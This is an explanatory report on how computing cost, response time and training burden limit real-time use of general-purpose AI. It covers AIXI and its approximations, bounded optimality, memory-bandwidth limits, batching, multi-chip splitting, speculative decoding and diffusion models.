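# Computing cost and training burden as limits on using general-purpose AI in real time

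## What "too slow" and "too costly to train" mean

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing computer code, generating images or operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The best-known general-purpose systems run on large language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers that developers train on enormous amounts of text and then use to respond to whatever users request.

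A general-purpose AI system can have the skill a job requires and still be useless for it, because its answer may arrive too late or cost more than paying a person to do the work. It may also be impossible to gather enough data and human instruction to train the system in the first place. These three problems have different causes, although people often describe them all as "AI is too expensive". Fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

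### Possible, timely and affordable

Computer science has usually asked whether a program gives the right result separately from what resources the program uses. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this separation as the default, with real-time systems among the exceptions. An extreme example shows what the default leaves out. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe a chess program that picks the correct move every time but can need 10<sup>50</sup> times as long as the game allows. Their name for this property is calculative rationality: the program eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it began to think. They prefer a different standard, bounded optimality, under which a good program is one that behaves as well as possible on the computer it actually has. (Formal theories of general intelligence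 run into the same trouble in a purer form.)

Time limits vary widely between jobs. Suppose a driver-assistance system that watches the road through a camera has a tenth of a second to brake when somebody steps out in front of the car. A research assistant receives forty papers at six in the evening and must deliver a summary by eight the next morning. That allows fourteen hours, about half a million times as long.

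The task sets both deadlines, whatever computer is used. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers nearly three metres in a tenth of a second, and fitting a slower chip doesn't give it more time to react to a pedestrian. The research has to be ready for a meeting at eight. Whether a model is too slow therefore depends on the task as well as the model and the machine it runs on. The same model on the same machine can be far too slow for the car and finish the research with hours to spare.

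In engineering, a real-time system must respond within a stated deadline, often of milliseconds. This report uses the term somewhat more broadly, for any setting where the world keeps changing while the system decides, so that a late answer loses value. A brake command is worthless after impact, while a reply in conversation loses value gradually as the other person gets impatient or changes the subject. Averages are a poor guide when the value drops suddenly. If a car's system makes ten decisions a second and 99 percent of them are on time, it is late about once every ten seconds.

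Price is a separate matter, and whether it is affordable depends on what the job is worth and what else the buyer could do. The driver-assistance system makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $36 an hour, about as much as hiring a driver. The same $36 could be a bargain for the overnight summary, which would replace several days of reading.

### Tokens, forward passes and two kinds of speed

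A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters and 100 tokens make about 75 words.

In ordinary use the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes one forward pass. Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, defines this as the computation needed to generate the next token given all the tokens so far. Nearly all of it is multiplication and addition, and one such operation is a FLOP. (FLOP per second is then a measure of a computer's speed.) The amount of arithmetic depends mainly on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training has set. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token:

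FLOP per token ≈ 2 × number of parameters

A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for every token thus needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, and about 20 trillion for a 75-word answer.

The passes have to run one after another because each starts from the token that the last one produced. Suppose, for illustration, that a pass takes ten milliseconds. The model could then write ten tokens, or seven to eight words, in the car's tenth of a second, with no time left to process the camera image or move the brakes. It could write five million tokens, or close to four million words, over the research assistant's night. A specialised braking system avoids this difficulty because it doesn't write anything, and a small network can turn the image into a brake command in a single pass.

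Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before the visible answer. According to OpenAI, users don't see these reasoning tokens in the answer but are billed for them as output. The tokens also take time to generate. In an overnight job, a few thousand extra tokens only add to the bill, but in the car they would take many times longer than the deadline allows.

Latency is the time from a request or observation to the system's response. Throughput is the total work that a set of machines completes per second, however long any single answer takes. It is easy to mistake a gain in one for a gain in the other. In Steinhardt's example, a computer runs 1,000 forward passes side by side and each takes one second. The throughput is 1,000 passes a second, but the time for a pass is still one second and not one millisecond. The research assistant can make good use of throughput, because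 forty copies of the model can read one paper each. Forty copies of a braking system that takes two seconds will produce forty late answers. (Engineers can also split a single pass among several chips, which does reduce latency, though only up to a point.)

Operators of large public models have to trade speed against cost. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, notes that only throughput matters during training and that latency becomes a concern once people start using the model. The operator can process many users' requests together in a batch. Small batches give quick answers but leave much of the hardware idle. Increasing the batch size keeps the hardware busy and makes each token cheaper, but every user waits longer. A quick answer therefore tends to cost more than a slow one, even with the same model and chips.

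Latency can be measured in more than one way. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) defines it as the time from the request to the delivery of the final response, and lists the time to the first token separately. For someone reading the text as it appears, the wait for the first token may be the more frustrating delay. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) accordingly treats that wait and the gap between later tokens as important for interactive services, and total throughput as important for bulk work and the provider's costs. A braking system can't act on the first token of a command alone, so it depends on the time to the complete command.

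### What it took to train the system

The fourth question is how much data, computation and human work went into the system before anyone could use it. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives the standard approximation that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, while use takes 2. The extra 4 are for the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. Developers repeat this over a vast body of text, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

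A model can learn from three kinds of signal:

- Raw data contain their own answers. The model predicts the next word of a text, or the next frame of a road video, and the training program compares the prediction with what actually came next. This stage, pretraining, needs no human labels but an immense amount of data and computation.
- Manual supervision comes from people. They draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs, write model summaries of research papers, or say which of two answers is better. It is labour-intensive, and for expert work the labour is that of experts.
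- Automatic scores come from a program that checks the result of an attempt. A driving simulator can count collisions, and a test suite can show whether a piece of code runs correctly. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the model towards attempts that score well.

The last kind still depends on people to build the simulator, set the tasks and write the checker. The signals also differ greatly in how much a model can learn from one example.

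Training burden and running cost are separate quantities, but a developer can often trade one for the other. *Train Once, Deploy Many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2025) lists several ways to do this. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which adds to the training cost but makes each later use cheaper. Sampling many answers and keeping the best can let a less thoroughly trained model reach the same standard, but at a higher price per answer. A low price today may therefore be the result of heavy earlier spending on training.

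### The case against generality, and the case for it

Concern about the drawbacks of general software is older than language models. In May 1997, days after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the economist Robin Hanson observed that the winner was a focused, non-general program. In *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, Hanson (1997) accepted that software would one day match the breadth of human skill, but asked how long the drawbacks of generality might delay this. He argued that general software runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain. Because people already have a huge store of common sense, he suggested, it might make sense for a long time to leave general reasoning to them and give computers routine, specific tasks.

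Hanson had hand-written programs in mind, but his argument also applies to trained ones. A leading general model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more so that it can handle any request, as *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, points out, while many jobs are as narrow as sorting messages under a fixed set of labels. By the formula above, a specialised model with a hundredth of the parameters needs a hundredth of the arithmetic per token. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. They argue that most of those steps are repetitive and narrowly defined, so the buyer of a large general model pays for capacity that mostly goes unused. Generality also adds to the training burden, because a system meant for every task needs data, and often graders,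 for every task.

If that is right, a general system may reach human-level skill (the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can) some time before it is practical to use. Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Developers can improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each request. If the first human-level systems reach that level this way, they will be costly to run, whether or not generality itself is the cause.

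The opposing claim begins with the number of users. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as there are chips for, which Erdil and Besiroglu see as an advantage that no human worker has: it justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person. If training costs *C*, the system does *N* tasks, and running it costs *r* per task, then

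cost per task = *C*/*N* + *r*

In a hypothetical example, a general model that cost $500 million to train and does 100 billion tasks has a training cost of half a cent per task, while a specialised model that cost $5 million and does a million tasks has a training cost of $5 per task. Heavy use also helps reduce running costs, because the servers of a little-used specialised model are harder to keep busy. Belcak and colleagues, who favour small models, accept this as a valid objection and consider the matter unsettled. They give less weight to the objection that a larger model's broader grasp of language gives it an edge even on narrow tasks, because a developer can train the small model further on the task.

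Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that large language models make general intellectual work cheaper per unit, but that the complexity behind a simple chat window has moved into infrastructure, compliance and specialist staff. Comparing only the price of a request leaves out this complexity.

Users can divide *C* among themselves but not *r*, since every use needs its own computation. However, *r* shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) grants that running costs can be heavy when a capability is new, but argues that the price of the same capability then falls quickly because smaller models learn to match larger ones, models reach the answer in fewer tokens, and chips deliver more arithmetic per dollar. *But won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, a page from the online supplement to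 the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that humans run on about 100 watts and learn from far less data than current models do. On this view, the high cost comes from current methods, and general intelligence need not be costly.

Both claims can hold for the same system at different dates. Saying that running costs fall allows for a period when they are too high, so the dispute is largely about how long that period lasts. But the replies address some burdens better than others. Spreading the training bill over more users makes each answer cheaper but no faster. A smaller model of equal skill is usually both cheaper and faster, so some of the fall in price comes with lower latency. A price cut that comes only from fuller batches or cheaper electricity does not help a car that has a tenth of a second to brake.

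## Why complete generality is expensive to compute

The best-known formal theory of general intelligence centres on AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) starts by assuming unlimited computing power. Chess would then be trivial, because a program could search every possible game, but driving a car would still be difficult because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is. Hutter offers AIXI to fill this gap, as a definition of the best possible behaviour in an unknown world.

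### An agent that considers every explanation

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible before its last cycle, *m*. It starts with no information about its surroundings, so it treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of them and drops those whose output contradicts what it has observed. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so shorter programs count for more.

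Suppose a button has been pressed fifty times and a lamp has lit up each time. One program lights the lamp at every press, and another lights it for the first fifty presses and never again. Both fit the record, but if the program that stops takes ten more bits to write, it gets only about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI would therefore assign a high probability to the lamp lighting again and a small one to it staying dark.

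Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = arg max<sub>aₖ</sub> Σ<sub>oₖrₖ</sub> … max<sub>aₘ</sub> Σ<sub>oₘrₘ</sub> [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

Here aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward of cycle k. The sum on the far right runs over every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Some of these actions, observations and rewards have already happened, and the rest belong to a possible future that AIXI is considering. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future. From right to left, each of the other Σs averages over the possible next observations and rewards, and each max picks the best action, ending with the action that AIXI takes now.

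AIXI weighs infinitely many explanations of its environment, and planning with even one of them would take an enormous amount of computation. If each cycle allows four possible actions and sixteen possible responses, a ten-cycle plan has 64<sup>10</sup> branches, more than a billion billion.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If a program could, someone could build an environment that runs it to predict the agent's next action. The environment would give no reward while the agent acts as predicted, and full reward forever once the agent does anything else. Because this environment is a program, AIXI includes it among its possible explanations with some fixed weight. After enough cycles without reward, the expected reward for continuing to act as predicted is close to zero, while the expected reward for a different action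 is at least that fixed weight. AIXI always takes the action with the higher expected reward, so it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

Leike and Hutter show that, for some choices of the universal machine that runs its explanations, no program can compute the original, infinite-future version of AIXI even in the limit, which means revising its answer until it settles on the right one, without having to signal that it has got there. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, which is very hard to establish. Another is that the original definition counts only futures in which the world never ends. A program can approximate AIXI in the limit if the agent may choose any action within a small margin of the best and also counts rewards in worlds that end. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, their results leave open whether a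 program can compute the exact version in the limit. But nobody can tell how long the approximation will take, so it doesn't help an agent that must act by a deadline.

### Trying every short program

Hutter's remedy is AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and gives each of them at most *t* steps per decision. These programs are strategies for acting and not explanations of the world. Each one proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. The procedure is:

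1. Before the first decision, go through all strings of a chosen length in search of mathematical proofs that a particular program never overestimates its future reward. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are at most *l* bits long.
2. In each cycle, run all of these programs for up to *t* steps. A program that runs out of time gets an estimate of zero.
3. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, record the result and return to step 2.

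The proofs prevent a bad program from winning with an inflated estimate. Hutter shows that AIXI-tl then does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any program within the same limits whose honesty has a short enough proof. A good program that cannot justify its choices in this way gets no hearing. The time per decision is of the order of

*t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>

There are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 bits. If AIXI-tl has to run them all at a microsecond each, one decision takes 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> seconds, about three million times the age of the universe. Yet 100 bits can hold only about twelve characters of ordinary text. A billion billion parallel processors would shorten the wait to about fifteen days, but making the strings sixty bits longer, or seven to eight characters, would cancel the gain. AIXI-tl also has to search for proofs. It does this only once, but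 the search takes far longer than any reasonable number of decisions, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, applies a similar idea to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number. It runs all programs in turns and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If a program of *l* bits can find the solution in *t* steps, the whole search takes about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps, and nobody needs to know *l* or *t* beforehand. For a 20-bit program, that is about a million times the program's running time, which is sometimes acceptable. Hutter reports that the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a practical 2004 version of this search, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

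AIXI needs a great deal of computation but little data. Hutter expects that no other unbiased agent would need substantially fewer interaction cycles to learn, and he calls the separation of data efficiency from computing time a key insight of the theory. For example, an RSA-encrypted message and its public key together contain all the information about the original text, so AIXI has almost nothing left to learn. A real computer still has to find the prime factors of the key, which takes impractically long if the key is long enough.

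### A version that runs on a workstation

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, presented the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run. The agent uses prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. These trees predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits (up to 96 in the tests). They overlap so much that the agent can average over all of them without going through them one by one, and the work grows only in proportion to their depth. The agent also samples hundreds or thousands of possible futures instead of considering every one, concentrates on those that begin with promising actions, and looks between two and twelve cycles ahead.

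*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) reports fuller results. The agent had to learn eight small games by trial and error, without knowing the rules. The table shows what the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally on a workstation with eight processor cores.

| Game | Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Find the one rewarding cell of four, without seeing where it is | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
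| Cheese maze | Find the cheese, seeing only the adjoining walls | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, then open the other | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | The same, but stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner without any view of the grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
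| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who always repeats a winning rock | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | Bet with a three-card deck against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The amount of experience the agent needed and the time it took per decision were separate problems. It needed 200 times as much experience for Kuhn poker as for the tiger game, but took about 100 times as long over each decision in the tiger game. More data would not have made it quicker at choosing a door, nor would a faster processor have reduced the number of poker hands it had to play.

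The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent could see only adjoining walls and any food or ghosts in a straight line from it, though it could also smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its score improved with both more experience and more search.

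This is an achievement for one program with no knowledge of the games, but it gained speed by giving up most of AIXI's generality. The agent does badly wherever a tree of limited depth predicts badly, and a large tree needs a prohibitive amount of experience. The agent could not learn to drive from a camera because, according to *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, expecting it to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic.

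### Deciding when to stop thinking

In these tests the game paused while the agent searched. In real time, the agent must also decide when to stop searching. Its search is an anytime algorithm, which means it can return an answer whenever it has to stop, and the answer tends to improve with more time.

More thinking is worthwhile only while the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the delay. Let *Q*(*t*) be the expected value of acting on the answer available after time *t*, leaving aside any loss from waiting. Then

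value of thinking for *d* longer = *Q*(*t* + *d*) − *Q*(*t*) − cost of waiting *d*

Suppose a trading program's best order is worth $50 after one second of search, $75 after two, $87.50 after three and $93.75 after four, but the market moves during the search, costing the program $10 a second. The third second adds $12.50 and the fourth only $6.25, so the program should trade after three seconds, for a net gain of $57.50. If waiting cost $30 a second, it should trade after one. If waiting cost $10 a second but the computer were twice as fast, the program should trade after two seconds, when it would have done as much searching as the slower computer does in four. It would then trade earlier and with a better order, for a net gain of $73.75.

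The number of simulations the agent needed varied by game. On most games it already did well with 1,000 simulated futures per decision, but the two tiger games needed 25,000 for nearly optimal play. The search method also mattered. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* compares the agent's search with a simpler planner that used the same number of simulations but chose every action after the first at random. Results were equal or close on seven of the eight games. On extended tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order, the average reward per cycle was 3.97 with the full search and −0.97 with the simpler planner.

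An agent cannot calculate the value of thinking exactly, since that would take time as well. Bounded optimality moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who looks for the best program and not the best action:

best program = arg max<sub>*p*</sub> *V*(*p*, *M*, *E*)

Here *p* ranges over the programs that the machine *M* can run, and *V* measures how well the machine does in the environments *E* when it runs *p*. AIXI's formula contains no machine, so it has no penalty for slowness.

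In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian show how to find bounded-optimal programs efficiently for one class of agent designs. They also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if a machine faster by some constant factor would let it match the best program on hard enough problems. The universal form of the standard must hold however value depends on time, including when there is an unknown deadline.

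A system can handle an unknown deadline by running a version of its program built for one second, then versions built for two, four and eight seconds, and so on. If the deadline comes at fourteen seconds, the four-second version is the last to finish. The last version to finish always had at least a quarter of the available time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

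Someone still has to find the best program, and for an agent that must handle any situation, that search could be as hopeless as AIXI-tl's. But the search takes place before the agent starts work, so it doesn't have to finish in real time.

### Broad competence without exhaustive search

The formula *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> gives the running time of one method. A generally competent system can need less computation than that, as the human brain evidently does. People learn languages, trades and games, and make most everyday decisions within seconds, on a fraction of the body's 100 watts. Estimates of how much computation this takes differ widely, which affects several forecasts. The brain is also much less general than AIXI. It is very good at recognising faces but poor at multiplying eight-digit numbers, and it is not guaranteed ever to find the pattern in arbitrary data.

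A trained network avoids the search too. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a network of 100 billion parameters is a string of 1.6 trillion bits, and nobody could try all strings of that length. Training starts from one random string and repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the errors. Training on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but it is done only once. Each token afterwards needs a single forward pass of 200 billion FLOP, whereas AIXI-tl would have to run up to 10<sup>30</sup> programs for every decision, even if programs were limited to 100 bits. However, the developer gives up AIXI-tl's guarantee. Training may miss better programs, and the network may fail in situations unlike its training data.

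The forum essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, describes training as a form of precomputation. A child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer has to add repeatedly and can use the table to multiply longer numbers. Similarly, a network stores patterns during training and reuses them on new inputs, sometimes for unexpected tasks. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, could identify images reasonably well with little modification.

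Some sceptics conclude from the human brain that an artificial general intelligence would be of little use even if somebody built one. They argue that the world already has billions of general intelligences, many of whom will work for a few dollars an hour, yet nobody thinks that doubling the population would double the rate of discovery. Progress often depends on materials, instruments and experiments, which more thinking does not supply. The usual reply is that an artificial system need not resemble an extra person, since it could be faster or cheaper, or its copies could work together better than people do. The sceptics are right that a general system has to beat the price of human labour, at least for work that people can do in time, but their argument does not show that no system can.

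The essay on inference speed raises the more basic objection that learning and inference may both have minimum times that no design can avoid. It first points out that data can support only so many conclusions. For example, someone told that the first two of three siblings are a boy and a girl cannot infer the sex of the third. Even when the data settle a question, reaching the answer takes several steps that build on one another. A system can skip steps only if it already has the knowledge they would have produced, and that knowledge took time to acquire. On this account, humans seem to learn quickly from little data because evolution did much of the learning over many generations.

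The existence of some minimum time is hard to dispute, but the argument doesn't establish how long it is. The essay's example is finding the exact shortest route through a few hundred cities, which its author says would take longer than the lifespan of the universe. Trying every route would take that long, since there are about 10<sup>372</sup> routes through 200 cities. However, programs that exploit the structure of the problem have found the exact answer for tens of thousands of cities, and approximate methods come within a few percent for millions. One reader made a similar point about human learning, noting that multiplication also has a minimum time, but nobody would expect all of humanity to multiply faster than a ZX81, a home computer from 1981.

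Other readers questioned how much evolution could have contributed, since the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data. The author answered that turning a genome into a person adds information, but later largely accepted that the inherited part could be very compact. If so, a much better starting point for machine learning may be possible.

Another reader cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that could learn chess or Go from the rules alone and reach superhuman strength in about an afternoon. This took millions of practice games, which is a great deal of processing by the essay's standard. The games fit into an afternoon because many machines played at the same time. Extra machines cannot run steps at the same time when each step depends on the one before, as with a language model's successive forward passes.

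## What sets the response time of a large model

A language model's response time depends on how many forward passes it makes, how long each pass takes, and what else has to happen before the system can act.

### From request to action

When someone asks an assistant in a distant data centre to move a meeting, the request first crosses the network. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 50 milliseconds for the round trip, or half of the braking system's tenth of a second. The request may then queue until the server has room for it.

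Next, the model reads the request, which is quick because all the input tokens already exist and the chips can process them in parallel. The server caches the intermediate results so the model can use earlier text without processing it again. Writing the answer takes much longer because each new token needs its own pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates both times for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Under ideal conditions, the rack takes about one millisecond to read an 8,000-token request and at least 868 milliseconds to write a 1,000-token answer.

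To move the meeting, the assistant also has to use a calendar. The model writes a command, waits for the calendar program to run it, and reads the result before continuing. An agent may go round this loop many times before it acts. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey of robots that run on general-purpose models, approximate the delay as

*T* ≈ *N* × (*t*<sub>model</sub> + *t*<sub>tool</sub> + *t*<sub>net</sub>)

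where *N* is the number of calls to the model, and the terms in brackets are the time that the model, the tools and the network take per call. In an invented example, an agent makes six calls, each with four seconds of model time, half a second of tool time and a tenth of a second on the network. It takes 27.6 seconds to act. A model twice as fast would reduce this to 15.6 seconds, and even an instantaneous one would leave 3.6 seconds. If the agent could do the same work in two calls of the original length, it would need only 9.2 seconds.

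The software around the model can also cause much of the delay. In one test environment, OpenAI engineers traced slow sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, to the way a program allocated memory. Switching to a different allocator made each turn 25 times faster but raised peak memory use by about 30 percent.

A robot's surroundings change during *T*, so the robot acts on outdated information. An object on a conveyor belt moving at 20 centimetres a second travels five metres in 25 seconds. Dong and colleagues cite a test in which a humanoid robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, spent more than an hour on a single attempt at handling objects, with about 90 percent of that time spent waiting for the model.

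### Why memory is the bottleneck

The part of a chip that does arithmetic can hold only a tiny fraction of a large model. During every forward pass, the weights (the stored values of the parameters) have to travel to it from the chip's main memory. The speed of that transfer, the memory bandwidth, sets a minimum for the whole pass:

time per token ≥ bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Active weights are those the model uses for a given token. For example, 200 billion active weights stored at half a byte each fill 100 gigabytes. A chip whose memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, the rated speed for each GB200 chip, takes 12.5 milliseconds to read them. The same chip can do the arithmetic for one token, 400 billion FLOP, in about 0.04 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would not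 generate text any faster.

At 12.5 milliseconds a token, 2,000 reasoning tokens take 25 seconds. A 100-millisecond deadline allows eight tokens, or about six words.

Real servers do not reach this minimum. Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version of the model. In the best fit, the memory delivers only 30 percent of its advertised bandwidth, though this figure also reflects some of the communication between chips. Each pass takes another 5 milliseconds because of fixed delays such as scheduling and coordination, which alone would limit the server to 200 passes a second.

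For every new token, the chips also have to read the cache, which grows with the conversation. In Kimi K2.6, the cache takes up nearly 0.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,500 tokens and over 4 gigabytes for one 15 times as long.

### Sharing a server and splitting a model

Once the weights are in the arithmetic units, the chip can use them to compute the next tokens for many users. In the 100-gigabyte example, about 300 users could share each transfer of the weights before the arithmetic took as long as the transfer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that this is the ideal batch size in the simplest case, a single chip handling short requests. Answers come no faster with a smaller batch, which leaves some of the chip's capacity unused. A larger batch slows every answer and doesn't reduce the cost per token.

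On a real server the wait grows before that point, because each user adds a cache for the chips to read and more traffic between chips. By Epoch AI's idealised formula, the Kimi rack needs 0.87 seconds to complete a batch of 10 requests and 1.3 seconds for a batch of 870. Each user in the larger batch waits 1.5 times as long, but the rack produces about 58 times as many tokens a second, which cuts the cost per token by the same factor. Doubling the batch to 1,740 doubles the wait to 2.6 seconds without lowering the cost per token any further.

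An operator who wants to make each answer faster can divide the weights among several chips, each of which reads its own share at the same time. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the network, and each exchange takes a few millionths of a second or more. Erdil's simplified formula for the time per token is

*L* × 4 × 2*h* × (√*n* − 1) + *W* ÷ (*n* × *B*)

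Here *L* is the number of layers, 4 is the number of exchanges per layer, *h* is the delay of one hop between chips (about a millionth of a second), *n* is the number of chips, *W* is the size of the weights in bytes and *B* is the memory bandwidth of one chip. As *n* increases, the second term shrinks but the first grows. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, on Nvidia's H100 chips.

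| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 21.5 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 12.3 ms | 82 |

The fastest arrangement uses 26 chips, and adding more makes every token slower, regardless of budget. The slowdown on the largest installations would be gentler than the table suggests, because engineers would link the chips in a more efficient pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, without these delays an operator could quadruple the speed for each doubling of the cost per token, indefinitely.

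Larger models gain more from being split across chips, so their speed falls more slowly than their size grows. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the minimum time per token rises with the square root of the number of parameters. This agrees closely with Google's measurements of its PaLM models, which took 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. The largest model had about 67 times as many parameters as the smallest and took eight times as long per token.

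### Ways to speed up generation

One remedy is to use fewer weights per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the rest stay idle. Erdil calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a model of this type, has a top speed of 215 tokens a second on H100 chips. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which is smaller overall but uses all its weights for every token, is 122. The benefit is greatest when one user has the server to themselves. If one expert in sixteen is active for each token, a single token uses a sixteenth of the expert weights. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so a batch of 16 tokens uses about 64 percent of those weights on average, and a batch of 64 uses about 98 percent.

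A small model has fewer weights to read in any batch. Dong and colleagues describe ZAP, a robot-control model with 27 billion parameters. It took an average of 146 seconds on real tasks, compared with 397 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, and both models succeeded 96.7 percent of the time. This result covers only one set of robot tasks and doesn't show that ZAP could replace Astra in other work.

Engineers can also store each weight less precisely. Kimi K2.6 would occupy 2 terabytes at sixteen bits per weight but occupies 500 gigabytes at four bits, so its weights can be read four times as fast. However, with the 30 percent bandwidth and 5-millisecond fixed delay that Epoch AI estimated, the time for a pass falls only by about half, from about 16.6 to 7.9 milliseconds, because the fixed delay is the same at any precision. Rounding the weights too coarsely also makes the model's answers worse.

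Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass of the large model. A small draft model first guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, which is possible because they are already written and it can read them side by side, as it reads a request. It works as follows:

1. The draft model writes *g* tokens, one after another, and records the probability *q* that it gave to each.
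2. The large model calculates its own probability *p* for each of these tokens.
3. The program accepts a token if *p* is at least as high as *q*, and otherwise accepts it with probability *p*/*q*.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the large model's probabilities, adjusted for what the draft model has already proposed.

The output has the same distribution as text from the large model alone, so quality does not suffer. If a round has *g* guesses and each has a chance *a* of acceptance, the round yields an average of (1 − *a*<sup>*g*</sup>)/(1 − *a*) tokens. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent for models of the Llama family. With four guesses and a rate of 80 percent, a round yields an average of 2.95 tokens. If a draft pass takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, the round takes as long as 1.4 passes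 of the large model, so generation is about 2.1 times as fast.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best current versions triple the rate of generation but raise total output only 1.6 to 2 times, because the method does not speed up reading the input. It also helps less with text that is hard to guess, and it stops raising output once a server is so busy that arithmetic is the bottleneck, because checking the guesses also takes arithmetic.

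Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise many positions in each pass until the text is finished, rather than writing tokens in order. If a 200-token block needs 20 passes, the model makes a tenth as many passes as an ordinary one. Inception Labs, which sells such models, reported in 2025 that its small coding model, Mercury Coder Mini, generated more than 1,000 tokens a second on H100 chips. However, each pass has to process the whole block, so the advantage shrinks when many users share the chips. Using fewer passes also makes errors more likely, because tokens the model fills in at the same time may not fit together.

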